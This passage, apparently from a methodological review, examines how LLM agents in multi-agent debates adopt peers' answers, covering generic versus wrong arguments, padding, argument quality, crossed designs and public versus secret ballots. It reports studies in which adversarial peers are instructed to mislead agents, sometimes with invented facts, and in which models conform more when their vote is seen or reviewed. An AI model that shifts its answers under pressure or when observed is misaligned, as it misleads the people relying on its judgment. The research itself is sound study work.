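| Specific wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Generic reasoning raised adoption by 13.4 percentage points in GPT-4o and lowered it by 12.0 points in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with an assertion. The difference of −1.4 points in Qwen3-Plus was not statistically significant. Replacing the generic text with a specific wrong argument raised adoption in all three models, by 8.8 points in GPT-4o, 25.4 points in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18.0 points in Qwen3-Plus.

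Leaving out a condition would have changed the conclusions. Without the generic text, an experimenter would have attributed GPT-4o's whole 22.2-point rise over the assertion to the wrong argument, although more than half of it also occurred with text that contained no argument. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the wrong argument's effect looks almost twice as large when compared with the generic text as with the assertion, because the generic text made the model less likely to follow the peer. A peer that merely insisted it was right moved Qwen3-Plus by 14.4 points but had practically no effect on GPT-4o.

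#### How the cases were chosen

The rates are poor estimates of how often a bad argument misleads these models. To study harmful adoption, Hao and colleagues took all 500 cases from 100 questions on which GPT-4o agents had seemed to abandon a correct answer after reading their peers' reasoning. They then tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus on the same questions, which they hadn't chosen for those models' weaknesses. GPT-4o's much higher rates therefore don't show that it is the most easily misled of the three.

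The "earlier answer" in the prompt also complicates the result, because it matched GPT-4o's actual answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o had originally given the answer that the peer proposed. In those cases, an agent that adopted the peer's proposal may have been returning to its original answer, which would not count as a flip from its baseline. This could account for much of the 64.4 percent after a bare answer.

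Since the questions and the assigned answers were the same in all four conditions, the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. But Hao and colleagues did not match the messages for length. The generic reasoning was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the wrong arguments were about 100 tokens longer still. GPT-4o's adoption rate rose with length, so length could partly explain either increase. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's adoption rate fell after the generic text, which a general tendency to believe longer messages can't explain.

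#### Repeating the test

GPT-4o's response to generic text did not replicate well in other versions of the experiment. With different messages and new calls, again on 500 cases, generic reasoning produced 65.6 percent adoption, only 2 percentage points more than a bare answer, while the specific wrong argument produced 77.8 percent.

Another version shows that the choice of cases can easily create an effect. Hao and colleagues selected 145 cases in which GPT-4o had kept the assigned correct answer both when it reconsidered alone and when it saw the peer's bare answer, so adoption after a bare answer was zero by construction. Adoption rose to 29.7 percent with generic reasoning and 54.5 percent with a wrong argument, so the generic text appeared to add almost 30 points.

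They then reran the same 145 cases with independent calls and somewhat different prompts and messages. GPT-4o now adopted the wrong answer in 45.5 percent of cases after a bare answer, 48.3 percent after an assertion, 50.3 percent after generic reasoning and 72.4 percent after a wrong argument. Most of the apparent effect of generic text had disappeared. Some of the 145 agents had probably resisted the bare answer by chance in the first run, and a single no-peer run has the same weakness.

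By contrast, the extra adoption after a specific wrong argument appeared in every version and every model. In the independent calls, adoption was 22 points higher than after generic reasoning. So on these factual questions, an argument's content affects the models beyond the effect of its presence, even when the argument is wrong.

### What length and repetition can do

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides earlier evidence on length. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered a factual exam question correctly on its own, then answered it again after another small model, Hunyuan-7B, argued for a wrong answer. Hunyuan-7B can write out its thinking before it composes a reply. Zhao and colleagues sent Qwen2.5-7B the reply alone, the reply with the thinking, or the reply with other material in place of the thinking. This material included padding, random tokens and a repeated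 conclusion, each with exactly as many tokens as the thinking it replaced.

| Sent along with the argument | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan-7B's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding tokens | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking about the question | 32.4% |

Padding increased adoption nearly as much as real thinking did, and repeating the conclusion increased it more. Adoption rose with the length of the padding, from 47.0 percent with 20 tokens to 55.6 percent with 200 and 67.8 percent with 1,000.

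Zhao and colleagues next kept the total length at 362 tokens, the average length of the thinking, and varied how many times the conclusion appeared. One copy surrounded by padding led to about 73 percent adoption, some 11 points more than padding alone, and ten copies led to about the same. Whether the conclusion came at the beginning, middle or end also made little difference.

Going from 100 to 200 padding tokens raised adoption by about 3 points, which helps estimate how much the unmatched lengths in Hao and colleagues' experiment matter. If GPT-4o were equally sensitive to length, the extra 100 tokens in the wrong arguments would explain about a third of its 8.8-point increase. In a similarly sensitive model, they would explain only a small part of an increase as large as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 25.4 points. This is a rough guess, because padding is not prose and the models are very different.

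Hunyuan-7B's argument was present in every condition, so the tests show only what padding adds to an argument, not whether it can replace one. A long run of meaningless tokens might also disrupt the reading model instead of persuading it. The correct answer was always option A and the proposed one always option D, so a disrupted model that shifted towards D for any reason would look persuaded. A condition with padding but no argument would have tested this. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two positions in their wider experiments, the differences between models persisted but the rates changed.

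The low figure for another model's thinking also has more than one possible explanation. Zhao and colleagues take it as a sign that flawed or contradictory reasoning makes a message less convincing. But the thinking came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that had been instructed to defend a wrong answer. Its thinking may often have mentioned the right answer, which would have given Qwen2.5-7B a good reason not to change its own.

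Zhao and colleagues ran the padding tests only on factual questions. Elsewhere in the study, models gave way more often on 1,000 contested claims than on exam questions, but a smaller change counted as giving way on the contested claims. A model that supported a claim had only to become neutral, whereas on an exam question it had to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Removing the answer or the reasoning

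The best evidence on how the parts of a message affect an agent's answers to questions about values comes from Batra and colleagues, who edited real messages instead of writing new ones. They took the first round of exchange in their three-agent discussions and selected cases in which at least one peer disagreed with the focal agent. The agent then read the peers' full messages, only the line stating each final answer, or everything except that line. In a no-peer version, it read none of their messages.

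If *X* is the agent's own earlier answer and *Y* is the peer's, their measure is

*m* = log P(*Y*) − log P(*X*)

The effect of each version is the change in *m* compared with the no-peer version. The reasoning share is then

*s* = Δ(reasoning) / [Δ(answer) + Δ(reasoning)]

For Qwen3.5-9B on value questions, the answer alone shifted *m* by 0.60 and the reasoning alone shifted it by 1.39, so the reasoning's share of the total was 70 percent. These shifts multiplied the odds of *Y* against *X* by 1.8 and 4, respectively. The reasoning's share on value questions was 68 percent for Gemma-4-E4B and 66 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was slightly lower on knowledge questions, at 66 percent.

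A share like this makes most sense if the separate effects of the two parts add up to the effect of the full message. In Qwen3.5-9B they almost did, since the full message shifted *m* by 1.97 and the parts shifted it by 0.60 and 1.39, a total of 1.99. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full message shifted *m* on value questions by 1.06 more than the sum, so the odds were nearly three times what the separate parts would predict. That surplus appears only when the answer and reasoning are together, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them. In Gemma-4-E4B, the full message had less effect than the sum across all the questions. The figure of about two thirds therefore summarizes the results for Qwen3.5-9B better than those for the other two models.

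The effect of the reasoning-only message combines the peer's implied answer, the length and style of the text, and whatever reasons it contains, so the result doesn't show that two thirds of the influence came from good reasons. The peer's answer is still easy to infer after the last line of the message is deleted. If the question is whether a school should group pupils by ability, several sentences in favour of grouping make the answer obvious. The reasoning-only message is also much longer than the answer line, and the study doesn't compare it with generic text of the same length.

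Batra and colleagues measured *m* by having the agent complete the same phrase that the peers had used to state their answers. Part of the answer line's effect may therefore come from the agent copying a letter after a familiar phrase, which would make the measured reasoning share too low.

Even if the reasons themselves persuaded the agents, they may not have been good reasons. Hao and colleagues' wrong arguments swayed all three models. In the study's ordinary discussions, the clearest cases of persuasion by argument seem to be the 487 adoptions that occurred only after agents read their peers' reasoning. Only 146 of these corrected a mistake, while 166 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and 175 exchanged one wrong answer for another. Some of the 487 were surely chance flips, but the reasoning still did not reliably lead agents to the truth. On value questions, the same mixture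 of good and bad persuasion could be mistaken for thoughtful updating.

### Filler on opinion questions

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, September 2026) compared real arguments with filler of about the same length on 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Models debated the questions in pairs. The comparison used two models whose token probabilities are available, Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

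Before some of a model's turns, Qian prepared two versions of its prompt, one with the other model's latest reply and one with a repeated sentence about a moderator noting the time in place of that reply. Both versions ended with the model's earlier statement of its position and a question about how far it still agreed with it, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The model answered without writing any reasoning first, and Qian calculated the average rating from the probabilities the model gave each rating.

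When the other model had mostly disagreed and Qwen3.8-27B disagreed in return, its average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. Across all replies that disagreed, its most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons. Inkling's average rating hardly changed in the corresponding cases, at 6.97 after filler and 6.84 after the argument.

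Qwen3.8-27B's response depended on the other model's disagreement. Reading a substantive reply wasn't enough, since a reply that strongly agreed lowered the most likely rating in only 1 of 87 comparisons. Length can't explain the response either, because the filler was about as long as the argument.

However, the filler did not state the other model's current view. Qwen3.8-27B often had some idea of that view, because the prompt included both models' initial answers and earlier replies, but only the real reply stated the latest disagreement. The drop of about one point therefore combines the effects of a renewed objection and of the reasons for it. A third version, with one sentence of disagreement followed by filler, would separate the two effects.

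The change was also modest. Qwen3.8-27B still mostly agreed with its earlier text, and after a reply that disagreed, the probability of its chosen survey option rose by 3 points on average. In one exchange about university education, Inkling conceded that it had been wrong to call university a fundamental right but still rejected the claim about boys and girls. A model can give up a reason and keep its answer, and an experiment that records only the answer will miss this.

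Qian also privately told some models to oppose whatever the other had just said. Qwen3.8-27B's rating then fell by 1.23 points compared with filler, versus 0.50 points in the same debates without the instruction. About half of the uninstructed replies strongly agreed with the other model, so they gave it little to reconsider. When uninstructed replies did disagree, the rating fell by 0.9 to 1.2 points, similar to the drop with instructed objections. The larger overall drop therefore doesn't show that invented objections were more convincing than sincere ones.

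### Empty text about a moral question

None of these experiments used all seven conditions on a moral question. The content-free messages would be the hardest to write, because almost anything can count as a moral reason. "Most people could live with this answer" is empty on a question about sinus infections, but on the promise question it suggests that the answer is a fair compromise. An experimenter can check a text by attaching it to different answers. If the focal agent starts at 5, adding the same generic paragraph to answers of 3 and 7 should move it about equally far towards each, compared with the bare answers. The two answers need to be equally far from 5 because distance mattered so much in Wang and Koch's study.

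Experimenters could also borrow a real argument from a different dilemma. An argument about whether a museum should return a statue has the length, vocabulary and confidence of moral reasoning but has no bearing on whether to break a promise to prevent harm. They would have to avoid related topics, since an argument about lying or loyalty could easily apply to promises too. An obviously misplaced argument also makes the peer look confused, which may lower adoption, as generic text did in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

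Whichever kind of text the experimenter chooses, they need several examples of it. Hao and colleagues tried three wordings of their generic reasoning on GPT-4o, and adoption ranged from 20 to 39 percent, although the wordings were tested on somewhat different sets of cases. An experimenter who used only one wording could conclude that empty text is nearly harmless or that it is almost as effective as an argument. Ten or more wordings, spread evenly over the dilemmas, would show how much the result depends on phrasing. The analysis should treat each wording as a cluster, just as it does each question.

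## Crossing argument quality with peer pressure

A larger group of peers may change how the focal agent judges an argument. For example, the agent might reject a bad argument from one peer but accept it once two more peers share the argument's conclusion. An experimenter can't detect this by varying only the number of peers. The experimenter has to cross argument quality with group size, testing good and bad arguments with both few and many peers.

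This requires moral arguments that are bad by some standard other than their failure to persuade. Hao and colleagues could call an argument wrong because their exam questions had right answers, but the promise question doesn't have one.

### Strong and weak arguments in people

The usual precedent is the work of the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who wrote strong and weak arguments for requiring university students to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) crossed the quality of the arguments with their source's expertise, and also varied how much the issue mattered to the reader personally. People's attitudes depended most on the quality of the arguments when the issue mattered a lot to them, and most on the source's expertise when it mattered little. Soffer and colleagues' models behaved a little like this, since group labels influenced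 them less when they reasoned before answering.

Petty and Cacioppo called a message strong if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts in people who thought about it, and weak if it prompted mostly unfavourable ones. According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes the main result true by definition. If strong arguments failed to persuade attentive readers, researchers would conclude that the arguments had not been strong. He compared the finding to the news that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried". The difference between involved and uninvolved readers is still informative. But if an experiment on agents defines a good argument as one that moves language models, it can't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of pressure.

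Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, divided argument quality into strength and valence. Strength is the probability that a proposal would have the claimed consequence, and valence is how desirable that consequence is. One of Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments was that the exam would raise starting salaries, and one of their weak arguments was that it would make students more anxious. These consequences differ in valence, while doubt about whether the exam would raise salaries concerns strength. Areni and Lutz's participants saw a difference in valence between the two sets of arguments but none in strength.

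For the 2002 paper, two judges assessed all 18 arguments using critical questions, such as whether the claimed effect could have another explanation. For the strong arguments, 90 percent of the answers were favourable and 3 percent unfavourable. For the weak arguments, the figures were 71 and 25 percent. The weak arguments did worse on both strength and valence.

The paper also describes an experiment in which 60 students read about the benefits of an exam. The benefits were equally desirable in both versions, but the support for them was either sound or flawed. In the flawed version, for example, grades had risen at a university that introduced the exam, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The flaws made no measurable difference to the students' attitudes, even when the exam was coming to their own university. Only 2 of the 302 thoughts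 they wrote down mentioned a flaw. With 15 students per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but most students seem not to have noticed the flaws.

This is awkward for moral questions because people notice an argument's valence, which is where they disagree about values. They may overlook defects in its strength, which an experimenter can identify without taking a moral side. So if an agent follows a flawed argument, the experimenter needs to know whether it can see the flaw. One way to check is to show the agent the argument in a separate session, without peers, and ask whether it contains an error. If the agent finds the error there but adopts the conclusion when three peers support it, it has probably given in to peer pressure. An agent that never finds the error may just be bad at judging arguments.

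### Defects that do not depend on values

Hoffmann and Catrambone argue that we can at least identify what makes an argument objectively bad. They propose eight criteria, which go beyond the common rule that reasons must be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. On moral questions, acceptability is the risky part of that rule, because people with different values accept different premises.

The promise question also needs more detail before anyone can make a false claim about it. Suppose Sam has promised a friend not to reveal the friend's gambling debts. The friend's business partner doesn't know about the debts and is about to invest her savings in their firm. The friend still wants Sam to keep quiet. A rating of 2 means that telling her is mostly unacceptable, and 6 means mostly acceptable.

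| Defect | Argument for 2 | Argument for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | "He admitted the debts because he trusted Sam. If Sam tells, he may hide his next problem from everyone." | "She can't protect her savings from a risk she doesn't know about." |
| False factual premise | "She already knows about the debts, so telling her would achieve nothing." | "He no longer minds who knows, so telling her would betray nobody." |
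| Invalid inference | "It is wrong to break a promise for personal gain, so it is wrong to break this one." | "People may break some promises, so Sam may break this one." |
| Irrelevance | "The firm has had the same name for ten years, so Sam should keep quiet." | "The firm's office is close to the station, so Sam should tell her." |
| Circular restatement | "Sam should keep quiet because telling her would be the wrong thing to do." | "Sam should tell her because that would be the right thing to do." |

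A reader can confirm each of these defects without deciding what Sam should do. The argument "Loyalty to a friend matters more than someone else's money" has none of them. Many people would reject it, but only because they rank the two values differently. An experimenter who labeled it a bad argument would be scoring agents on whether they share the experimenter's values.

Invalid inferences are the hardest to keep free of values, because readers fill in missing premises. Someone who thinks all promise-breaking is equally wrong could supply the missing premise in the first inference without noticing that it was missing.

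False premises allow the cleanest comparison, because the experimenter can make the premise true by changing the scenario, so the sound and flawed arguments have identical wording. For example, "She already knows about the debts" is true in a version where the friend has told her. Changing the scenario will probably shift the agent's own view too, so each version needs its own no-peer control.

A flawed argument shouldn't contain a reason for the other side. According to *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020), some of the weak arguments in published studies described undesirable consequences of the proposal they were supposed to support, and so worked as counterarguments. An agent that keeps its answer after reading such an argument may be responding to the reason against changing it, which the experimenter would mistake for resistance to pressure.

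The type of argument also matters. In *Arguing about desirable consequences*, Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens had 235 people rate 30 claims that some consequence was desirable, each supported by an argument from analogy, authority or further consequences. An analogy fails if the two cases differ in an important way, but whether a difference is important can itself be a moral question. Arguments from consequences are safer, as long as the flaw concerns how likely the consequence is and not how bad it would be.

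### Checking the texts

The experimenter should write arguments for both answers at each level of quality. If all the sound arguments favoured 2 and all the flawed ones favoured 6, an agent that simply preferred keeping promises would seem to respond to argument quality.

Several raters then judge each text without knowing its intended quality or how many peers will support it. It is better to ask them whether the argument contradicts the scenario, or whether its conclusion follows, than to ask how persuasive it is, because asking about persuasiveness would bring back O'Keefe's problem. The raters should include people on both sides of the dilemma. If only the raters who would tell the partner find a fault in an argument for silence, they may just be disagreeing with its values, so the experimenter should drop the text.

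Sound and flawed texts should also match in length and tone. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, suggest that people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength because good arguments tend to be longer and more detailed. They cite an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which readers who seemed to rely on such shortcuts agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with a message containing three. Sparks and Areni varied both the quality of a message's arguments and the power of its language. They found support for the view that style can influence people in several ways, such as by acting as a superficial cue or by distracting them from the arguments. Circular restatements are especially hard to match for length because they are naturally short and anything added to lengthen them has no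 content.

As with content-free messages, each combination of dilemma, side and quality needs several texts. Four sound and four flawed arguments for each side make 16 texts per dilemma, or 320 for 20 dilemmas.

### Distance and quality in 78 dilemmas

Wang and Koch had to deal with argument quality in their first study, which tested how agents respond to views at different distances from their own. For each of 78 dilemmas, GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each of the seven ratings, 546 arguments in all. The focal agent saw its own earlier rating and one of the arguments, then rated the dilemma again. Distance was the gap between the agent's earlier rating and the rating the argument supported, so for an agent that had answered 5, an argument for 3 was at distance 2.

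The table shows how much of the gap the agent's average rating closed when the argument favoured the other side of the scale.

| Model | Distance 1 or 2 | Distance 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 40% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 24% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 12% |

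Wang and Koch conclude that models accommodate nearby views and resist those beyond a certain distance, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as an exception. But they divide the change in rating by the distance, which exaggerates the pattern. An argument that always moved the rating by 0.8 points would close 40 percent of a gap of 2 but only 16 percent of a gap of 5. Phi-4's figures look much like this. GPT-4o does move less for distant views, by roughly 0.35 points compared with 0.6 for near ones. Wang and Koch's other main measure, the probability of the exact rating that the argument recommended, has a similar problem, because an agent that moves by a fixed amount ends up further from a distant target.

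Distant views might also have come with worse arguments. To check this, Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 messages for persuasiveness, clarity and fit with the intended position, without telling it the distance. They added these ratings to their regression, along with each message's length and emotional tone. Before the adjustment, each extra point of distance reduced the gain in the recommended rating's probability by 3 to 9 percentage points in every model except DeepSeek-V3.2. The adjustment changed this effect by only 3 to 19 percent across the eight models. It grew in six of them, for example from 9.3 to 10.2 points in Qwen-3.7-Max. If worse arguments alone explained the effect, adjusting for quality should have made it smaller.

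Wang and Koch's comparison with 17 factual questions shows little about the effect of distance, because the models hardly moved towards the wrong answers. In three of the four models, the average probability of the recommended rating changed by no more than 7 points at any distance. A model that barely moves towards a nearby wrong answer can't move much less towards a distant one. In the fourth model, GPT-5.4-mini, distance had a significant effect, but in the opposite direction.

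### Why adjustment is weaker than random assignment

Adjusting for quality works only as well as the ratings measure it. Suppose distance has no effect of its own and an agent's movement depends entirely on the quality *Q* of the argument, which happens to fall with distance *D*:

*Q* = −*aD* + *e*

Here *a* is the loss of quality per point of distance, and *e* is the variation among messages at the same distance. The judge's score is *S* = *Q* + *r*, where *r* is the judge's error. If the errors are unrelated to everything else, a regression of the agent's movement on both *D* and *S* gives distance the coefficient

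−*a*(1 − *λ*), with *λ* = Var(*e*) / [Var(*e*) + Var(*r*)]

*λ* is the share of the variation in scores at a given distance that reflects real differences in quality. With perfect ratings, *λ* is 1 and the false distance effect disappears. If *λ* is 0.5, half of the effect remains after the adjustment.

In Wang and Koch's study, *λ* could well be low. GPT-4o wrote every message under the same instruction to be persuasive, so messages at the same distance probably differed little in quality. The judge was also one of the eight models under test. It wasn't shown the distances, but its own view of each dilemma may have affected its ratings.

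Wang and Koch also had GPT-4o write five new sets of arguments for 20 of the dilemmas, and tested four models on them. The distance effect kept its direction in 19 of the 20 analyses, so it is unlikely to depend on a few chance phrasings. But the persuasiveness ratings depended mostly on the dilemma and the position (intraclass correlation 0.83), so if a distant position is hard to defend, all five new arguments for it will probably be weak.

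Their interpretation is still plausible, because adjusting for even inaccurate ratings should have shrunk a false effect a little, and in most models the effect grew. But the judge did not rate whether the arguments had false premises or invalid inferences, so the adjustment may have missed these flaws entirely.

Random assignment avoids this dependence on ratings. The experimenter writes sound and flawed arguments for every position, then draws the argument and the number of peers at random for each run. This makes the number of peers unrelated to the argument's quality and to every other feature of the text, including those nobody thought to rate. Distance is harder to randomise because it depends on the agent's own view, but sound and flawed arguments will still be equally common at every distance.

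### A model for the crossed design

In a crossed version of the promise trial, the focal agent starts at 5. One peer answers 2 and gives an argument, which is sound in half the runs and flawed in the other half. In half the runs of each kind, two more peers also answer 2 but give no reasons, so the number of peers rises without adding arguments. If *p* is the probability that the agent adopts 2, a logistic model of the results is

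log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁*N* + β₂*G* + β₃*NG* + *u*

*N* is the number of extra peers, 0 or 2. *G* is 1 for a sound argument and 0 for a flawed one. The question effect *u* lets some dilemmas have higher adoption rates than others in every condition. β₁ is the effect of each extra peer when the argument is flawed, and β₂ is the effect of a sound argument when there is only one peer. β₃ is how much the effect of each extra peer changes when the argument is sound.

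The table shows five patterns for a typical dilemma. All the figures are invented. In 10 percent of runs without peers, the agent moves to 2.

| Pattern | One peer, flawed | One peer, sound | Three peers, flawed | Three peers, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure capitulation | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Pure response to reasons | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Mixture | 20% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Pressure drowns out quality | 20% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
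| Peers add weight to good reasons only | 20% | 50% | 20% | 80% |

In the mixture, the odds of adoption are 1 to 4 with one peer and a flawed argument. A sound argument multiplies them by 4, so β₂ is log 4, or about 1.39. The two extra peers also multiply them by 4, so each one doubles the odds and β₁ is log 2, or about 0.69. A sound argument and two extra peers together multiply the odds by 16, which is 4 × 4, so β₃ is zero. In pure capitulation, β₂ and β₃ are zero because argument quality makes no difference. In a pure response to reasons, β₁ and β₃ are zero, and flawed arguments do no better than having no peers.

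When pressure weakens the effect of argument quality, two extra peers multiply the odds by 16 if the argument is flawed but only by 4 if it is sound, so β₃ is about −0.69. Such an agent judges arguments well when one peer disagrees but not when three do. The last pattern, with a β₃ of about +0.69, resembles Harkins and Petty's idea that additional speakers make listeners think harder.

With sound arguments, adoption rises from 50 to 80 percent in each of the last three patterns, so an experimenter needs runs with flawed arguments to tell the patterns apart. If adoption is equal for sound and flawed arguments, as in pure capitulation, the experimenter also needs to check separately that the agent can recognise the flaws.

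Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale. If peers double the odds of adoption, a rate of 5 percent rises to about 9.5 percent, and a rate of 50 percent rises to about 67 percent. The peers' effect is the same in both cases on the logistic model's scale, but in percentage points it is almost four times as large in the second case, so it makes sense to report the effect on both scales.

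Detecting an interaction also takes about four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size, because β₃ compares two differences and its standard error is about twice as large for the same number of runs. Peers may matter more on some dilemmas than on others, so the model should let β₁, β₂ and β₃ vary between questions and include a separate effect for each text.

### Number, ability, length and style

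In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) crossed some of these factors on tasks with correct answers: exam questions, decisions about using software tools, and a test of social bias. One agent read the answers and reasons of five peers and made the final decision. Between zero and five of the peers were adversaries instructed to argue for a particular wrong option.

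Part of the bias test uses short stories that leave out the information needed to answer a question, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. On the stories about gender, GPT-4o was right 97 percent of the time with no adversaries and 96 percent with two. Its accuracy fell to 83 percent with three, 38 percent with four and 17 percent with five. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 97 to 21 percent when all five peers were adversaries.

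These figures overstate the effect of the number of adversaries alone, because each adversary replaced a peer that was trying to answer correctly. The prompt also told the agent to base its answer on its peers' responses, so an agent that followed five unanimous peers may partly have been following instructions.

Ko and colleagues varied the adversaries' ability by changing which model wrote their arguments. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B answered exam questions correctly. With no adversaries, it was right about 39 percent of the time.

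| Number of adversaries | Arguments by Qwen2.5-7B | Arguments by Qwen2.5-14B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 37.6% | 1.2 points |
| 2 | 36.4% | 33.0% | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 29.9% | 22.6% | 7.4 points |

The larger model's arguments did more damage, and the difference grew with the number of adversaries. The two factors also reinforced each other on the scale of the logistic model. But each adversary made its own argument, so the extra damage may come from three clever arguments rather than one clever argument with three supporters.

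The adversaries' ability is also only a rough guide to the quality of their arguments. GPT-4o is generally more capable than Qwen2.5-14B, but with three adversaries, its arguments misled Qwen2.5-7B less on the exam questions than Qwen2.5-14B's did. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy against GPT-4o was 25.2 percent. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily persuaded by others from the same family. All the adversaries defended wrong answers, so the experiment only compares more and less convincing bad arguments.

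In the length test, a single adversary wrote arguments ranging from one sentence to three paragraphs. On the bias test, the longest arguments lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 3 to 4 points. They lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by about 10 points when the story contained the answer, and hardly at all when it didn't. The longest arguments also contain more claims, so the drop isn't due to length alone.

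Ko and colleagues also told adversaries to stress their credibility, to use logic and evidence, or to appeal to emotion. None of these styles made three adversaries more effective against Qwen2.5-7B. Against Qwen2.5-14B, appeals to credibility and logic lowered accuracy in every group of exam subjects. In ambiguous stories, all three styles lowered accuracy, by up to 7 points. However, the instructions allowed adversaries to invent facts and authorities. An agent that cannot check an invented statistic may reasonably treat it as evidence, in which case it has been deceived rather than pressured.

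A version about values would need a different outcome measure, because accuracy can't be scored without an answer key. The experimenter would measure adoption of the peers' position against the agent's own baseline without peers, and choose at random which side the peers defend. The same model should write all the arguments, so that quality doesn't vary with the writer's style. Only one peer should give a reason, and the final prompt should ask for the agent's own judgment instead of a synthesis of the group's views.

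*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers suitable material. In the study, models with assigned personas debated 131 everyday conflicts for which human judgments of blame averaged near the middle of the scale. The study also measured appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, but the debaters chose these appeals themselves and a language model rated them afterwards. A style that often wins may therefore just be the one debaters use when they have a good case. The experimenter has to assign styles to find out whether the style itself persuades.

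Emotional appeals are by definition irrelevant to an exam question. But when a peer describes how the business partner would feel on learning that her savings were gone and that Sam had known, the appeal is emotional and also bears on what Sam should do. The experimenter could have the same peer describe the partner's distress plainly in one condition and vividly in another, which would change the emotion but not the reason.

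## Public and secret answers

Changing the peers' number, names or arguments changes what the focal agent reads about the question or the people answering it. An experimenter can also keep these the same and change only who will see the agent's answer. In the promise trial, the three peers would answer 2 in every run. In half the runs, the experimenter would tell the agent in the prompt that the peers will see its new rating, and in the other half that nobody will. If the agent adopts 2 in 45 percent of the public runs and 30 percent of the secret ones, the 15-point difference can't come from what the peers said.

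Such a difference suggests normative influence, and Deutsch and Gerard used similar reasoning when they put students behind partitions. The 30 percent that remains when answers are secret is harder to interpret because it combines flips that would have happened without peers, informational influence, and any wish to fit in that persists despite a promise of secrecy.

Publicity may also change answers on its own. An agent might rate more cautiously whenever others will read its rating, and 2 may look like the cautious choice. The experimenter therefore also needs public and secret ballots without peers. The adoption rates below are invented.

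| | Secret | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **No peers** | 10% | 18% |
| **Three peers answer 2** | 30% | 45% |

Here answering publicly adds 8 points without peers and 15 points with them, so only 7 points depend on the peers' answers. *Phantom Consensus* (2026), a benchmark for group decisions, uses a related control. It first records each agent's private decision, then compares public decisions made after neutral text with those made after an explicit vote.

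### Two fruits and a named ballot

Bito and colleagues varied the social stakes in their vote on fruit for a shared room, in which the model's assigned preference conflicts with that of the peers it consulted. One condition stated that all other group members would see the model's name and vote. The other was identical except that it described a secret ballot. They ran each condition 120 times and counted votes for the peers' fruit, averaging over versions with the fruits swapped.

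GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama-3.1-70B voted for the peers' fruit more often on the named ballot than on the secret one when there were four peers. GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B did not.

Simple consideration for the others can't explain this difference, because a considerate voter would choose their fruit on a secret ballot too.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) also looked for normative influence, using cases in which a model's private evidence and the public evidence together made both answers equally probable. Models favoured their private evidence in a medical task and the public evidence in a legal one. But a model that overestimates the public evidence would also favour it, even without normative influence. Bito and colleagues' comparison of named and secret ballots avoids this problem, because the overestimate would affect both equally.

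They also tested three other changes to the prompt. The table shows how many of the six models conformed more in the first version than in the second.

| What changed | First version | Second version | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot | Named | Secret | 4 |
| Performance review | The vote will count in the model's review | It will not count | 5 |
| Relationship | The peers are regular teammates who will go on working with the model | They are strangers it will not work with again | 4 |
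| Knowledge | The peers have seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting | They have not seen it | 5 |

The review and relationship conditions also used a named ballot. The last row tests informational influence for comparison, because it changes the information the peers have instead of what the model stands to gain. Llama-3.1-8B did not respond to any of the four changes, so its lack of response to the named ballot is weak evidence about social pressure in particular. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but conformed much more when the vote counted in a review.

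Llama-3.1-70B already followed its peers 100 percent of the time on the named ballot, so a continuing relationship could not raise that rate. Bito and colleagues still count it among the five models that responded to the review. Both results can be right if the model conformed less when the prompt ruled out a review. In that case, the sentence ruling out a review lowered conformity, although it was meant as a neutral comparison. Testing a third version of the prompt that never mentions reviews would reveal this effect.

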